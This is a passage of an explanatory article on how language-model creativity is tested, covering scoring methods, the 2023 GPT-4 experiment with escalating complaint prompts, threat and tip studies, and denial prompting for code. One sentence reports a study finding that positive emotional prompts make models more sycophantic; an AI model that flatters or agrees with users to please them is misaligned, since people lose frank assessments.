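# Prompts, Role-Play and the Measured Creativity of Language Models

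## How creativity is tested and what a prompt changes

Large language models, which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The prompt is the text that a user or software developer supplies before the model answers, including any standing instructions. Psychologists have tested people for creativity since the middle of the twentieth century, and in the early 2020s researchers began giving language models the same tests. The models' scores depend a good deal on the prompt. Some wordings make the answers more original, some have no effect, and some make them more original but less useful. This dependence, usually called prompt sensitivity, complicates any claim that machines are more or less creative than people.

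### Original and useful

Most psychologists use the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is both original and useful (some write "novel" and "effective" to mean much the same). *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) illustrates the two criteria with an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but not original. Mark Runco also co-wrote the much-cited 2012 article on the definition.

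Their paper addresses how to turn two ratings into one score. Suppose a rater marks originality and usefulness from 0 to 1. Adding the marks gives the cinderblock aeroplane half of the maximum, which seems wrong for something that cannot fly. Multiplying them gives it zero but also lowers the scores of middling products, since 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, $C = U^{\alpha} O^{\beta}$, where $U$ is usefulness, $O$ is originality and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the square root of $UO$, so two marks of 0.5 give 0.5, and a zero on either mark still gives zero.

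They also allow for more factors, such as intention. In their view a machine has no intentions of its own, so a purely machine-made product would score zero on the version of the formula that includes intention, however good it was. Experiments with language models generally leave out intention and evaluate only the answers. Many measure only originality, which is half of the definition.

### Three tests

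Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, the examiner names an everyday object and the participant lists uses for it. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) asked people to list "as many (and varied) uses as you can" for a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band, with two minutes per object. For the rubber band, tying up hair is a common answer and dental floss a rare one.

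Raters usually score such a list on three measures. Fluency is the number of valid uses. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of use, so closing plastic bags and bundling wires count as one kind (tying things together), while erasing pencil marks and gripping bottles count as two. Originality is how unusual the uses are. Wong, Goes and colleagues point out in *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses* that the test covers the generation of ideas but not the social process through which people come to recognise a product as creative.

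The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT), developed by the American education researcher E. Paul Torrance, are a larger set. Scholastic Testing Service (STS) publishes a verbal and a drawing version. One verbal exercise, "Just suppose", starts from an impossible situation. In the study *Complex cognition and individual variability*, children had five minutes to write down what might follow if clouds had strings attached that hung to the ground. They earned a point for originality for each answer that was not on the manual's list of common ones. *The interplay of ADHD characteristics and executive functioning with the GPA* describes a drawing exercise in which participants have ten minutes to turn sets of parallel lines into as many pictures as they can. Scorers mark the verbal version for fluency, flexibility and originality. They mark the drawings for fluency, originality, amount of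 detail, abstractness of the titles and resistance to premature closure, which is roughly a willingness to leave a figure open for a while.

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task (DAT) to remove the need for human raters. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. A program keeps the first seven valid words and computes how far apart they are in meaning. Most people score between 65 and 90. The words arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body score about 50, while hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin score about 95. The rules exclude proper nouns and technical terms because very specific words artificially raise the score. The task does not check whether an answer is useful, and its designers acknowledge that it captures originality better than appropriateness.

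### Four ways of scoring

The DAT can be scored with arithmetic alone, but an AUT answer is a phrase, and a person or program has to judge how original it is. Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot (2019), in *Scoring divergent thinking tests*, reviewed how researchers make this judgment and found that practice varies widely even for originality alone. An originality score therefore means little unless one knows how it was produced.

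The oldest method uses human raters, some of whom score an idea by its rarity. Olson and colleagues gave no points to a use named by more than 10% of their participants, three points to a use named by fewer than 1%, and one or two points in between. The score then depends on who else took the test, and when. Pushing the card out of a smartphone with a paper clip was once a rare answer but had become one of the most common by 2021. Other raters judge each idea directly, typically from 1 to 5, on whether it is uncommon, remote from the obvious and clever. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) notes that training and paying raters costs a lot, that raters get tired, and that their tastes differ.

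Answers can be scored without a rater by measuring their distance in meaning from the object. An embedding model, a program that converts text into a list of numbers, places words that occur in similar contexts close together. Each list works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the object's arrow and the answer's arrow. Domanti and colleagues give the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63.

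Scoring answers by their semantic distance from the object in the question takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but many versions ignore word order, so using a pen to "record a break" and using it to "break a record" get the same score. The number of words in the answer also affects the score. Worse, distance does not measure usefulness, so a nonsensical use for a shovel can score very high. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, note that a simple program can do well on the DAT just by picking words that are far apart, without anything most people would call creativity.

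Trained scorers learn from human ratings. OCSAI is a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, trained further on 27,217 AUT answers and the marks people gave them. CLAUS, a similar system, learned from 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Such scorers match human ratings more closely than plain distance does, but they tend to give higher marks to longer answers, and they can only reproduce the tastes of the people whose ratings they learned from.

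Model judges are general language models instructed to rate answers, with no special training for it. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had models rate alternative uses from 1 to 5, with common or unfeasible uses at the low end and unexpected but practical ones at the high end. Earlier work had shown that a judge's ratings can shift with the order and length of the answers. Wong and colleagues add that the judge and the model it rates may have learned from similar data and so share preferences or blind spots. How well the ratings match human opinion varies with the task, and *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found the match weak in its comparison with human reviewers. A model judge also works from a prompt, so its ratings are sensitive to how that prompt is written.

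### One prompt, many answers

A person asked twice in a row for a use for a brick takes their first answer into account when giving the second. A language model that receives the same prompt in two separate conversations starts fresh each time, and it may well give two different answers. This is because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer rather than storing one answer per prompt, and the software then draws one answer according to those probabilities.

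The drawing happens in small steps. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the step after that. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of an answer $y$, the probability of the whole answer is

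$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor, which is why a change of wording at the top can affect every word of the answer.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. As an invented example, suppose a sentence begins "A brick could serve as a" and, at temperature 1, the next word is "doorstop" with probability 0.70, "paperweight" with 0.20 and "drum" with 0.10. At temperature 2 the probabilities become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and near zero the model practically always chooses "doorstop". Raising the temperature gives unlikely words, including silly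 ones, a better chance, but it keeps the candidates in the same order, so "drum" never becomes more likely than "doorstop". A different prompt can change that order because it changes the raw scores.

Researchers don't always control the temperature. Domanti and colleagues collected answers through the ChatGPT website, which didn't show the temperature or let them change it. To get ratings, they used the API at its default temperature of 1.0.

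Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, call the effect of prompts "distributional steering": the wording makes less typical answers more likely without changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The answer still varies from one draw to the next. Suppose a rater would find 20% of a model's answers original under a plain prompt and 40% under a more elaborate one (the numbers are again invented). Somebody who draws one answer from each prompt will get an original answer only from the elaborate prompt 32% of the time, only from the plain prompt 12% of the time, and from both or neither the remaining 56%. With a hundred answers from each, the gap would almost certainly show. Answers to the same prompt differ by chance, and a researcher who draws too few can easily mistake this sampling variation for an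 effect of the wording.

### One idea and a pool of ideas

Pool diversity is how much a set of answers differ from each other, so measuring it requires more than one answer. It does not always match the originality of the individual ideas. Schapiro and colleagues use "point creativity" for a single response that connects distant concepts and "distributional creativity" for repeated samples that give distinct responses. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), an AUT study, also scores originality and diversity separately.

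The usual measure of diversity starts from cosine similarity. For two arrows $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

that is, multiply the arrows number by number, add up the products and divide by the two lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Pool diversity is the mean of 1 minus this similarity over all pairs of ideas in the pool:

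$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr).$$

Three ideas make three pairs, seven make 21, and a hundred make 4,950.

This example uses invented arrows of two numbers each, where a real embedding would have hundreds. The pool holds three uses for a brick: a doorstop at (4, 3), a bookend at (3, 4), and grinding the brick into red pigment at (−3, 4). Each arrow has length 5. For the doorstop and the bookend, the products are 12 and 12, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. This distance is small, as it should be, because both uses keep something in place with a heavy block. The doorstop and the pigment have similarity 0 and distance 1.00. The bookend and the pigment have similarity 7/25 = 0.28 and distance 0.72. The mean of the three distances is about 0.59. The DAT score is the same calculation on seven words, multiplied by 100.

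If the three ideas were instead red pigment, face paint and a dye for cloth, all made from ground brick, a rater might well find them more surprising. But if their similarities were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, the diversity of the pool would be only 0.10. Each is an unusual use for a brick, but all three are more or less the same idea. Conversely, a garden wall, a doorstop and a makeshift hammer are quite different from each other, but they are all common answers.

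### One test item, three prompts

The table shows three kinds of prompt for the same AUT item, a brick. The plain and criteria-based versions adapt prompts from Al Rabeyah and colleagues. The role prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular person or type of person, is an invented example.

| Kind of prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | List five creative uses for a brick, in five words each. |
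| Criteria-based | List five creative uses for a brick, in five words each. A use is more creative if people would not expect it and it would still work. Think of objects with a similar shape, size or material that a brick could replace. Respect the laws of physics. |
| Role | You are a stage designer who builds sets out of scrap. List five creative uses for a brick, in five words each. |

The test item is identical in all three rows, and an examiner would probably say that all three set the same task. For the model, however, each row is a different value of $x$, with a different distribution over answers. In the experiment by Al Rabeyah and colleagues, the criteria-based prompt defines "more creative" in exactly the words that the model judges received for marking. It therefore gives the model the marking criteria, which the plain prompt leaves out. The role prompt contains no criteria either,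 so any effect it has must come from the kind of text that the model associates with stage designers, which could as easily be clichés about the theatre as good ideas about bricks.

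## Repeated demands for a better answer: the 2023 GPT-4 experiment

The model answers each of the three brick prompts once, but people who use chatbots often continue the conversation and ask for something better. In *Pushing GPT's Creativity to Its Limits*, Goes, Volpe and colleagues (2023) tested whether this makes the answers more creative. They repeatedly told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that its ideas were not good enough. The average scores rose after almost every complaint, though the experiment's design does not show why. Other researchers still reuse the paper's prompts.

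### The ladder of prompts

The experiment used the AUT and an adapted version of the TTCT drawing exercise. The AUT objects were soap, a fork, a paperclip, a wallet and a plate. The public version of GPT-4 could not yet work with images, so for the drawing exercise the experimenters described a simple figure in words, such as two circles with a large dot in the centre of each, and asked for five descriptions of a picture that would complete it.

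For both tests, the experiment used a series of requests, each more demanding than the one before. In the AUT, the plain request was for common uses of a fork, each five words long and without adjectives. The creative request replaced "common uses" with "creative alternative uses". The expert prompt added a definition of creativity (unexpected but also practical) and hints about shape, size, material and physics, much like those in the criteria-based brick prompt.

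After GPT-4 answered the expert prompt, the experimenters sent four more messages in the same conversation and collected a new answer after each. The messages were, in order, "Really? Is this the best you can do?", "I'm so disappointed with you" (with the hope that GPT-4 would put some effort in this time), "Stop with excuses and do your best this time", and "This is your last chance." The experimenters had drafted a longer list of messages, asked GPT-4 to rank them by pressure and urgency, and kept the top four.

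For each object or figure, they collected five responses to each version of the request and added two answers written by people. They then shuffled the 37 answers and asked GPT-4 to rank them from least to most creative and give each a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

| Request | AUT average | Figure average | One of the uses for soap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.04 | 1.28 | Wash hands and body |
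| Creative | 2.00 | 1.64 | Carve artistic soap sculptures |
| Expert prompt | 2.28 | 2.92 | Doorstop for lightweight doors |
| after "Really?" | 2.82 | 3.28 | Slippery surface for pranks |
| after "disappointed" | 3.34 | 3.88 | Fire starter with lint |
| after "excuses" | 3.68 | 3.88 | Insect repellent for plants |
| after "last chance" | 3.74 | 4.28 | Soap-based musical instrument |
| Written by people | 4.46 | 3.5 | Mouse transportation vehicle |

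In the AUT, the definition and hints raised the score 0.28 points above the creative request's, while the four complaints together added 1.46. Their successive gains were 0.54, 0.52, 0.34 and 0.06, which Goes and colleagues describe as fast convergence. With the figures, the expert prompt raised the score about as much (1.28 points) as all four complaints (1.36).

The averages are smoother than the scores for single items. The fork reached a perfect 5.0 after "disappointed" and then fell to 4.2 and 4.0. The plate scored 2.3 on the expert prompt, 2.3 again after "Really?", then 3.0, 2.6 and 3.0. So for some objects, GPT-4 rated its own answers no higher, or lower, after the later complaints.

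### How much the scores can support

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. The judging prompt repeated the definition of creativity from the expert prompt almost word for word, and that definition was still in the conversation when GPT-4 replied to the complaints. So from the expert prompt onwards, as with the criteria-based brick prompt, the conversation included the marking criteria.

Goes and colleagues defend GPT-4 as a judge because it ranked the conditions sensibly, with plain requests at the bottom and, in the AUT, human answers at the top. That is some evidence that GPT-4 can tell common uses from uncommon ones, but much weaker evidence that it can tell good unusual uses from silly ones. The human answers for soap averaged 5.0, the maximum, so GPT-4 must have given full marks to "mouse transportation vehicle", even though under its own definition a use that could not work belongs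 near the bottom.

The judging for the figures may not have been blind either. The prompt describes each list entry as a number, a description and an author, so GPT-4 apparently saw some label for where each answer came from.

The scores are also relative, because GPT-4 ranked all the answers for an object together. The same answer, a musical instrument made of soap, might have received a different score if the experimenters had left out the human answers or added fifty bad ones.

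The prompts for the figures ask for five completions at once, so the five responses probably came from a single reply. If so, the experiment contains only one draw per prompt and figure, and there is no way to tell how much a second conversation would have differed. The temperature was 0, which makes replies more repeatable but does not make them typical. Goes and colleagues also do not explain a few puzzling averages. The wallet scored 2.1 on the expert prompt and 3.7 after the last complaint, but five whole numbers cannot average to either score.

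None of this makes the rise in the AUT from 2.28 to 3.74 look like pure chance, since it is large and every object shows some of it. But even if the rise is real, the pressure need not have caused it. By the time GPT-4 reads "This is your last chance", the conversation contains four earlier lists as well as four complaints. In the notation of the previous section, with $f_1, \dots, f_4$ for the complaints and $y_1, \dots, y_4$ for the earlier lists, the software draws the last list from

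$$P(y_5 \mid x, y_1, f_1, y_2, f_2, y_3, f_3, y_4, f_4).$$

A model that has already suggested a doorstop will probably suggest something else next, and each round uses up more of the obvious ideas. A polite request for another list might have had the same effect. Goes and colleagues mention that Haase and Hanel had asked chatbots "What else?" to collect more uses, but they did not include this milder follow-up as a comparison.

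### A control that would separate pressure from another attempt

To test whether pressure matters, an experimenter would change only the follow-ups. Every conversation would start with the same expert prompt and run for five lists. One group would get the four original complaints, and a second would get "Please give another list" four times. A third could get "Good list, please give another", because even a neutral request to try again may suggest that the first attempt was poor. Finally, the experimenter would give the model the expert prompt in separate conversations, with no earlier lists to avoid, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

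Let $S$ be the average score of the last list in each group, with $S_{\text{expert}}$ for the separate conversations. The total gain then splits in two:

$$S_{\text{pressure}} - S_{\text{expert}} = (S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{expert}}) + (S_{\text{pressure}} - S_{\text{neutral}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of further attempts and the second is the effect of the harsh wording. Suppose the expert prompt scores 2.3 and the complaints raise the score to 3.7. If neutral requests raise it to 3.5, then 1.2 of the 1.4-point gain comes from further attempts. If they raise it only to 2.5, most of the gain comes from the harsh wording. The 2023 experiment measured the total gain on the left-hand side but did not measure the two effects separately.

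The sample would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent answers, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $\sigma$ is 1 point (an assumption, but a reasonable one on a five-point scale), a difference of 0.3 needs about 175 answers per group. With 25 per group, the most that five responses for each of five objects could provide, only differences of about 0.8 would show up reliably. The judges should be people, or at least a different model, they should not know which group an answer came from, and they should rate usefulness separately.

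Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used a fairly similar design but did not test pressure. They had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5, propose scientific ideas for 50 tasks and then revise each idea eleven times. The instruction was vague in some conversations (improve it, make it better, refine it) and named a quality in others, as in "Make this idea more novel and surprising" or a request for something more practical. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every version for originality and feasibility.

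Demanding novelty raised originality in the early turns, but feasibility declined as the turns went on. Vague requests often stopped helping after a few turns, and the ideas became repetitive. At the twelfth turn of the novelty condition, 84% of Claude's short phrases were still new to the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the figure was below 9% under every instruction, even though its answers had grown to as much as sixteen times their original length.

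This suggests that another attempt alone does little, and that it helps to name what should improve. The complaints to GPT-4 did not specify what to improve, but the definition of creativity was still in the conversation, so "do your best" had a fairly clear meaning. One important difference is that Javaji and colleagues showed the model only the previous version of its answer, so unlike GPT-4, it could not keep track of ideas it had already used.

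The paper gives two versions of its vague "neutral" prompts, and neither is strictly neutral. In the main text they tell the model that the idea "can be better", which is mild criticism, while in the appendix they tell it that the idea "is good", which is mild praise. Every conversation also opened with the promise of a reward if expert reviewers liked the idea, so the experiment had no group without an incentive.

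### The 2026 retest

Three years after the original experiment, Sang Bin Moon and colleagues reused its prompts as comparison conditions in *Breaking Homogeneity*, a study mainly about sets of personas. They tested the prompts on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, with seven everyday objects. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and used a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge.

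The 2023 GPT-4 experiment included a condition called "creativity-enhanced", which the paper describes inconsistently. One appendix describes it as the expert prompt, but the results list the expert prompt separately. The appendix that prints the wording shows that the condition was the full series of repeated demands, adapted to fit in a single message. The message instructs the model to write a list, copy out "Really? Is this the best you can do?", write a second list, and so on up to "This is your last chance" and a fifth list, which is the only one that counts.

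To measure originality, Moon and colleagues calculated how far each use was from the nearest common use of the object, and averaged these distances:

$$\text{Originality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{v \in V} d(u_i, v),$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the model's uses and $V$ is a fixed set of common ones. The distance $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where answers rarely vary. It has no upper limit, so the figures make sense only in comparison with each other. The judge also rated originality and usefulness from 1 to 5, and gave an overall creativity score using the 2023 judging prompt.

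| Condition | Originality (distance) | Originality (judge) | Usefulness (judge) | Overall creativity (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative request | 10.79 | 2.63 | 4.30 | 2.72 |
| Expert prompt | 11.25 | 2.28 | 4.39 | 2.71 |
| Debate, no complaints | 13.90 | 2.65 | 4.17 | 2.89 |
| Full ladder | 17.15 | 3.17 | 3.38 | 3.19 |

The expert prompt alone helped the newer model very little, and the judge rated the resulting answers as slightly less original than those from the simple creative request. The full ladder raised the distance measure by 59% but lowered usefulness by almost one point. Both changes are far larger than the variation between the five runs. On the judge's usefulness scale, 4 means that a use is easy to realise with very minor adaptations, and 3 means that it is possible but needs several adaptations.

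Whether that is a gain in creativity depends on how the two ratings are combined. Kim and Runco proposed a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights and the judge's ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the creative request gets $\sqrt{0.825 \times 0.408} \approx 0.58$ and the ladder gets $\sqrt{0.595 \times 0.543} \approx 0.57$. This is only a rough check, since the formula is meant for single products and these are averages. But the result is a tie, while the judge's overall score rose from 2.72 to 3.19. That overall score comes from the same kind of judging prompt that GPT-4 followed in 2023. Usefulness may well have fallen then too, and a single creativity score would not have shown it.

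The usefulness ratings are noisy. On a set of answers that people had already rated, the judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.41 for usefulness (1 would be perfect), while the two human raters' agreement with each other was 0.70. For originality, the figures were 0.57 and 0.68.

The retest has no neutral version of the ladder either. The closest is the debate condition, in which the model writes a list using each of two reasoning methods, revises each list after reading the other, and picks one, all without any scolding. This raised the distance measure to 13.90 but left the judge's originality rating at about the level of the creative request. So the ladder seems to do something that redrafting alone does not, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scolding. The debate has two rounds where the ladder has five lists, and it leaves out the expert prompt's definition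 and hints. The ladder's pressure is also odd, because the model is told from the start that it will reject its first four lists, and it writes the complaints itself.

### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) threatened models or offered them tips before asking difficult academic questions, and found no meaningful effect on overall performance. Models did much better or much worse on some individual questions, but there was no reliable way to predict which. Many users believe that pressure works in general, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's coverage of the experiment).

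This is evidence against using threats to get correct answers, but it doesn't settle much about originality. An exam question has a right answer that the model either can or can't work out, whereas a request for uses for a fork has many acceptable answers, and a small change in the prompt's wording can change which ones the model gives.

Other recent tests have the same limitation. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant positive effects in 176 of 3,390 responses, about 5%, and negative effects in roughly a third of the conditions. It counts longer answers and more formal vocabulary among the improvements, but neither is a sign of a better idea. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel and Liang (2026) compared joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity in prompts. Positive emotions made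 the answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with the user. This could be a drawback for someone who wants a frank choice among ideas.

Experiments that measure creativity have mostly not tested emotional prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares ten prompts, including a persona, an example and a version with spelling errors, but no threat, tip or plea. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) provides a suitable method. The researchers had GPT-4o write single emotional sentences that did not change the facts or difficulty of a question, then placed them in front of otherwise identical questions. The same sentences could go in front of an AUT item, with originality and usefulness scored separately.

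## Denial prompting: forbidding the method just used

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 received complaints that its last list was poor, but no instructions on what to avoid in the next one. In denial prompting, a model solves a problem, the experimenter identifies the methods in its solution and forbids one of them, and the model solves the same problem again. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, developed the procedure for programming problems. Programming suits the procedure because a computer can check that a program works by running it, so nobody has to rate the program's usefulness.

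### One problem through three rounds

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a program. In a separate request that left out the earlier conversation, they gave GPT-4 that program and a fixed list of 34 programming techniques, and asked it to name the ones the program contained. Their software then picked one of the named techniques at random, added it to a list of forbidden techniques at the top of the problem, and sent the problem back to GPT-4. The bans accumulated for up to five rounds. In a pilot test, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found.

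In symbols, let $x$ be the problem, $y_t$ the program from round $t$, $T_t$ the techniques in it and $C_t$ the bans so far, starting from an empty $C_0$. Each round does the following:

$$y_t \sim P(x, C_{t-1}), \qquad \tau_t \in T_t \setminus C_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = C_{t-1} \cup \{\tau_t\}.$$

The new ban $\tau_t$ is always a technique that the model has just used and that was still allowed.

One of the problems, "Points and Minimum Distance", comes from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The program receives an even number of integers and pairs them up as the coordinates of points to make the shortest path through all the points as short as possible. Distance is the horizontal plus the vertical difference. The solution is to sort the numbers, use the smaller half as horizontal coordinates and the larger half as vertical ones, and visit the points in order. For 15, 1, 10 and 5, this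 gives the points (1, 10) and (5, 15) and a path of length 4 + 5 = 9.

The program has to do this for many separate sets of numbers, so it needs a way to repeat the steps. The procedure produced the bans in the table, but the programs are reconstructions of what could have led to them.

| Round | Bans in force | A program that obeys them | New ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Goes through the sets with a for loop and sorts each one | For loop |
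| 2 | For loop | Uses a function that handles one set and then calls itself for the next (recursion), with an if statement to stop it | If statement |
| 3 | For loop, if statement | Counts down the sets with a while loop until none is left | While loop |

After three rounds, a programmer could still use options such as Python's map function, which applies one operation to every item in a list. The three bans restrict only how the program repeats its work, so it can still sort the numbers and split them in half. The fourth ban rules out sorting, so the program needs another way to find the smaller half, perhaps a heap, a data structure that always returns its smallest element first. Because the software picks the bans at random, chance determines whether a ban requires a new idea or only a new way of writing the old one.

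### The NeoGauge score

To compare models, Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 199 recent Codeforces problems from the easiest difficulty level and saved the bans. They gave each model the problems, each with its full list of bans. They also collected 30 correct human-written programs for each problem, about 5,900 in all.

Their score, NeoGauge, has two parts. The convergent part is 1 if the program passes the tests and obeys every ban, and 0 otherwise. The divergent part is the share of the program's techniques that appear in none of the 30 human programs. For $n$ problems with $t$ bans each, the score is the average product of the two:

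$$\text{NeoGauge@}t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,T_i \cap C_i = \varnothing\,]\;\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ is correct}\,]\;\frac{|T_i \setminus H_i|}{|T_i|}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of techniques in the model's program $y_i$, $C_i$ is the set of bans, and $H_i$ is the set of techniques in the human programs. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

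For example, on one problem with a single banned technique, GPT-4 wrote a program that used three techniques. Only one of them, recursion, did not appear in the human programs, so the divergent part of the program's score was 1/3. But the program did not work and used the banned technique, so its overall score was zero.

The convergent part is hard to dispute, but the divergent part is a crude measure of novelty. A program would gain points for including a pointless heap, and a brilliant new algorithm built from ordinary loops would get none. The bans can also raise the score mechanically. If a program uses a for loop, sorting and recursion, and only recursion is new, it scores 1/3. Removing the for loop to comply with a ban would raise the score to 1/2 without adding anything new.

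### What the models scored in 2024

Lu and colleagues ran their tests between December 2023 and April 2024, using a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. All the figures are percentages.

| Measure | No bans | 1 ban | 2 bans | 3 bans | 4 bans | 5 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Obeyed the bans | 100.0 | 75.4 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Correct and obeyed | 16.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
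| New techniques | 4.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| NeoGauge | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 used more unusual techniques when it had more bans, but mostly in programs that failed. NeoGauge peaks at one ban, but its rise from 1.0 to 1.4 amounts to less than one fully novel program among 199, so it could easily be chance.

Dividing NeoGauge by the share of programs that were correct and obeyed the bans is more informative, because it gives the average novelty of the successful programs. This average rises from about 6% with no bans to 17% with one. Some of that rise may be mechanical, but a single ban does seem to have pushed GPT-4 away from the usual methods. It also halved the number of successful programs.

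Without bans, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B scored close to GPT-4, but both dropped to zero within two bans. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because today's models solve problems of this level easily. Today's models may also have seen these problems in training, a risk that Lu and colleagues mention.

Lu and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 fell short of human-like creativity, but their comparison favours people. They collected only correct human programs and counted how many happened to avoid the banned techniques. With no bans, people therefore automatically score 100% on the convergent part, while GPT-4's first attempts score 16%.

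They also tested whether four strategies that help models write correct programs would make them more creative. For reasons of cost they used weaker models than GPT-4:

- **Tree search** explores many partial programs and favours the branches that pass more tests. It raised the share of new techniques in programs by CodeGemma 7B, a small Google model, from 5.2% to 13.0% without bans. NeoGauge rose only from 0 to 0.8, and with three or more bans it stayed at zero.
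- **Self-correction**, in which the model revises its program after written feedback, raised GPT-3.5's share of successful programs from 2.5% to 14.7%. The share of new techniques fell slightly, and NeoGauge went from 0.25 to 0.54.
- **Planning** the steps before writing the code had a similar effect to self-correction.
- **Sampling** five programs and keeping the best one did not raise NeoGauge at all.

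Lu and colleagues describe this as no significant improvement. The gains from self-correction and planning each amount to less than one extra program, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

### Asking for something different

A ban on a named technique works only if someone can break a solution down into techniques, which is difficult for a business idea or a use for a brick. A looser instruction is to ask for something unlike all previous answers and let the model decide what counts as different.

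Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, compared this with asking for each idea separately. In early 2023 they ran an online contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which means reusing materials instead of throwing them away. The contest attracted 125 eligible entrants. The researchers also had GPT-4 produce ideas in two ways. In "independent search", each idea came from a new conversation with the same prompt. In "differentiated search", GPT-4 produced ideas one after another in a single conversation, and the researchers told it each time to make the next one different. According to a summary of the published paper, Business Data Solutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026), the instruction was to "tackle a different problem than the previous ones" and propose a different solution.

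Three hundred people with some experience or knowledge of the field each rated 13 ideas without knowing where they came from. According to the summary, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were:

| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human entrants | 3.51 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4, separate conversations | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4, told to differ each time | 3.47 | 3.46 |

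The instruction to differ closed most of the gap in novelty, and Boussioux and colleagues report in the 2023 version of the paper that it didn't make the ideas less valuable. In his slides *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving* (2024), Boussioux multiplies novelty by value for a creativity score out of 25. The human ideas averaged 12.3, and GPT-4's differentiated ideas scored about 0.4 higher, which is only weak evidence of a difference. People still produced more of the ideas that evaluators found extremely novel.

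This is better evidence than the GPT-4 experiment with complaints, because people judged the ideas and rated novelty and value separately. But it also lacks a group that gets a plain request for another idea. GPT-4 could see its earlier ideas only in the single conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing those ideas.

The 2023 paper suggests that GPT-4 needs such an instruction because a language model's answers tend towards the most common patterns in its training data. Every new conversation starts from those same patterns.

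### "Outside the box" against formal methods

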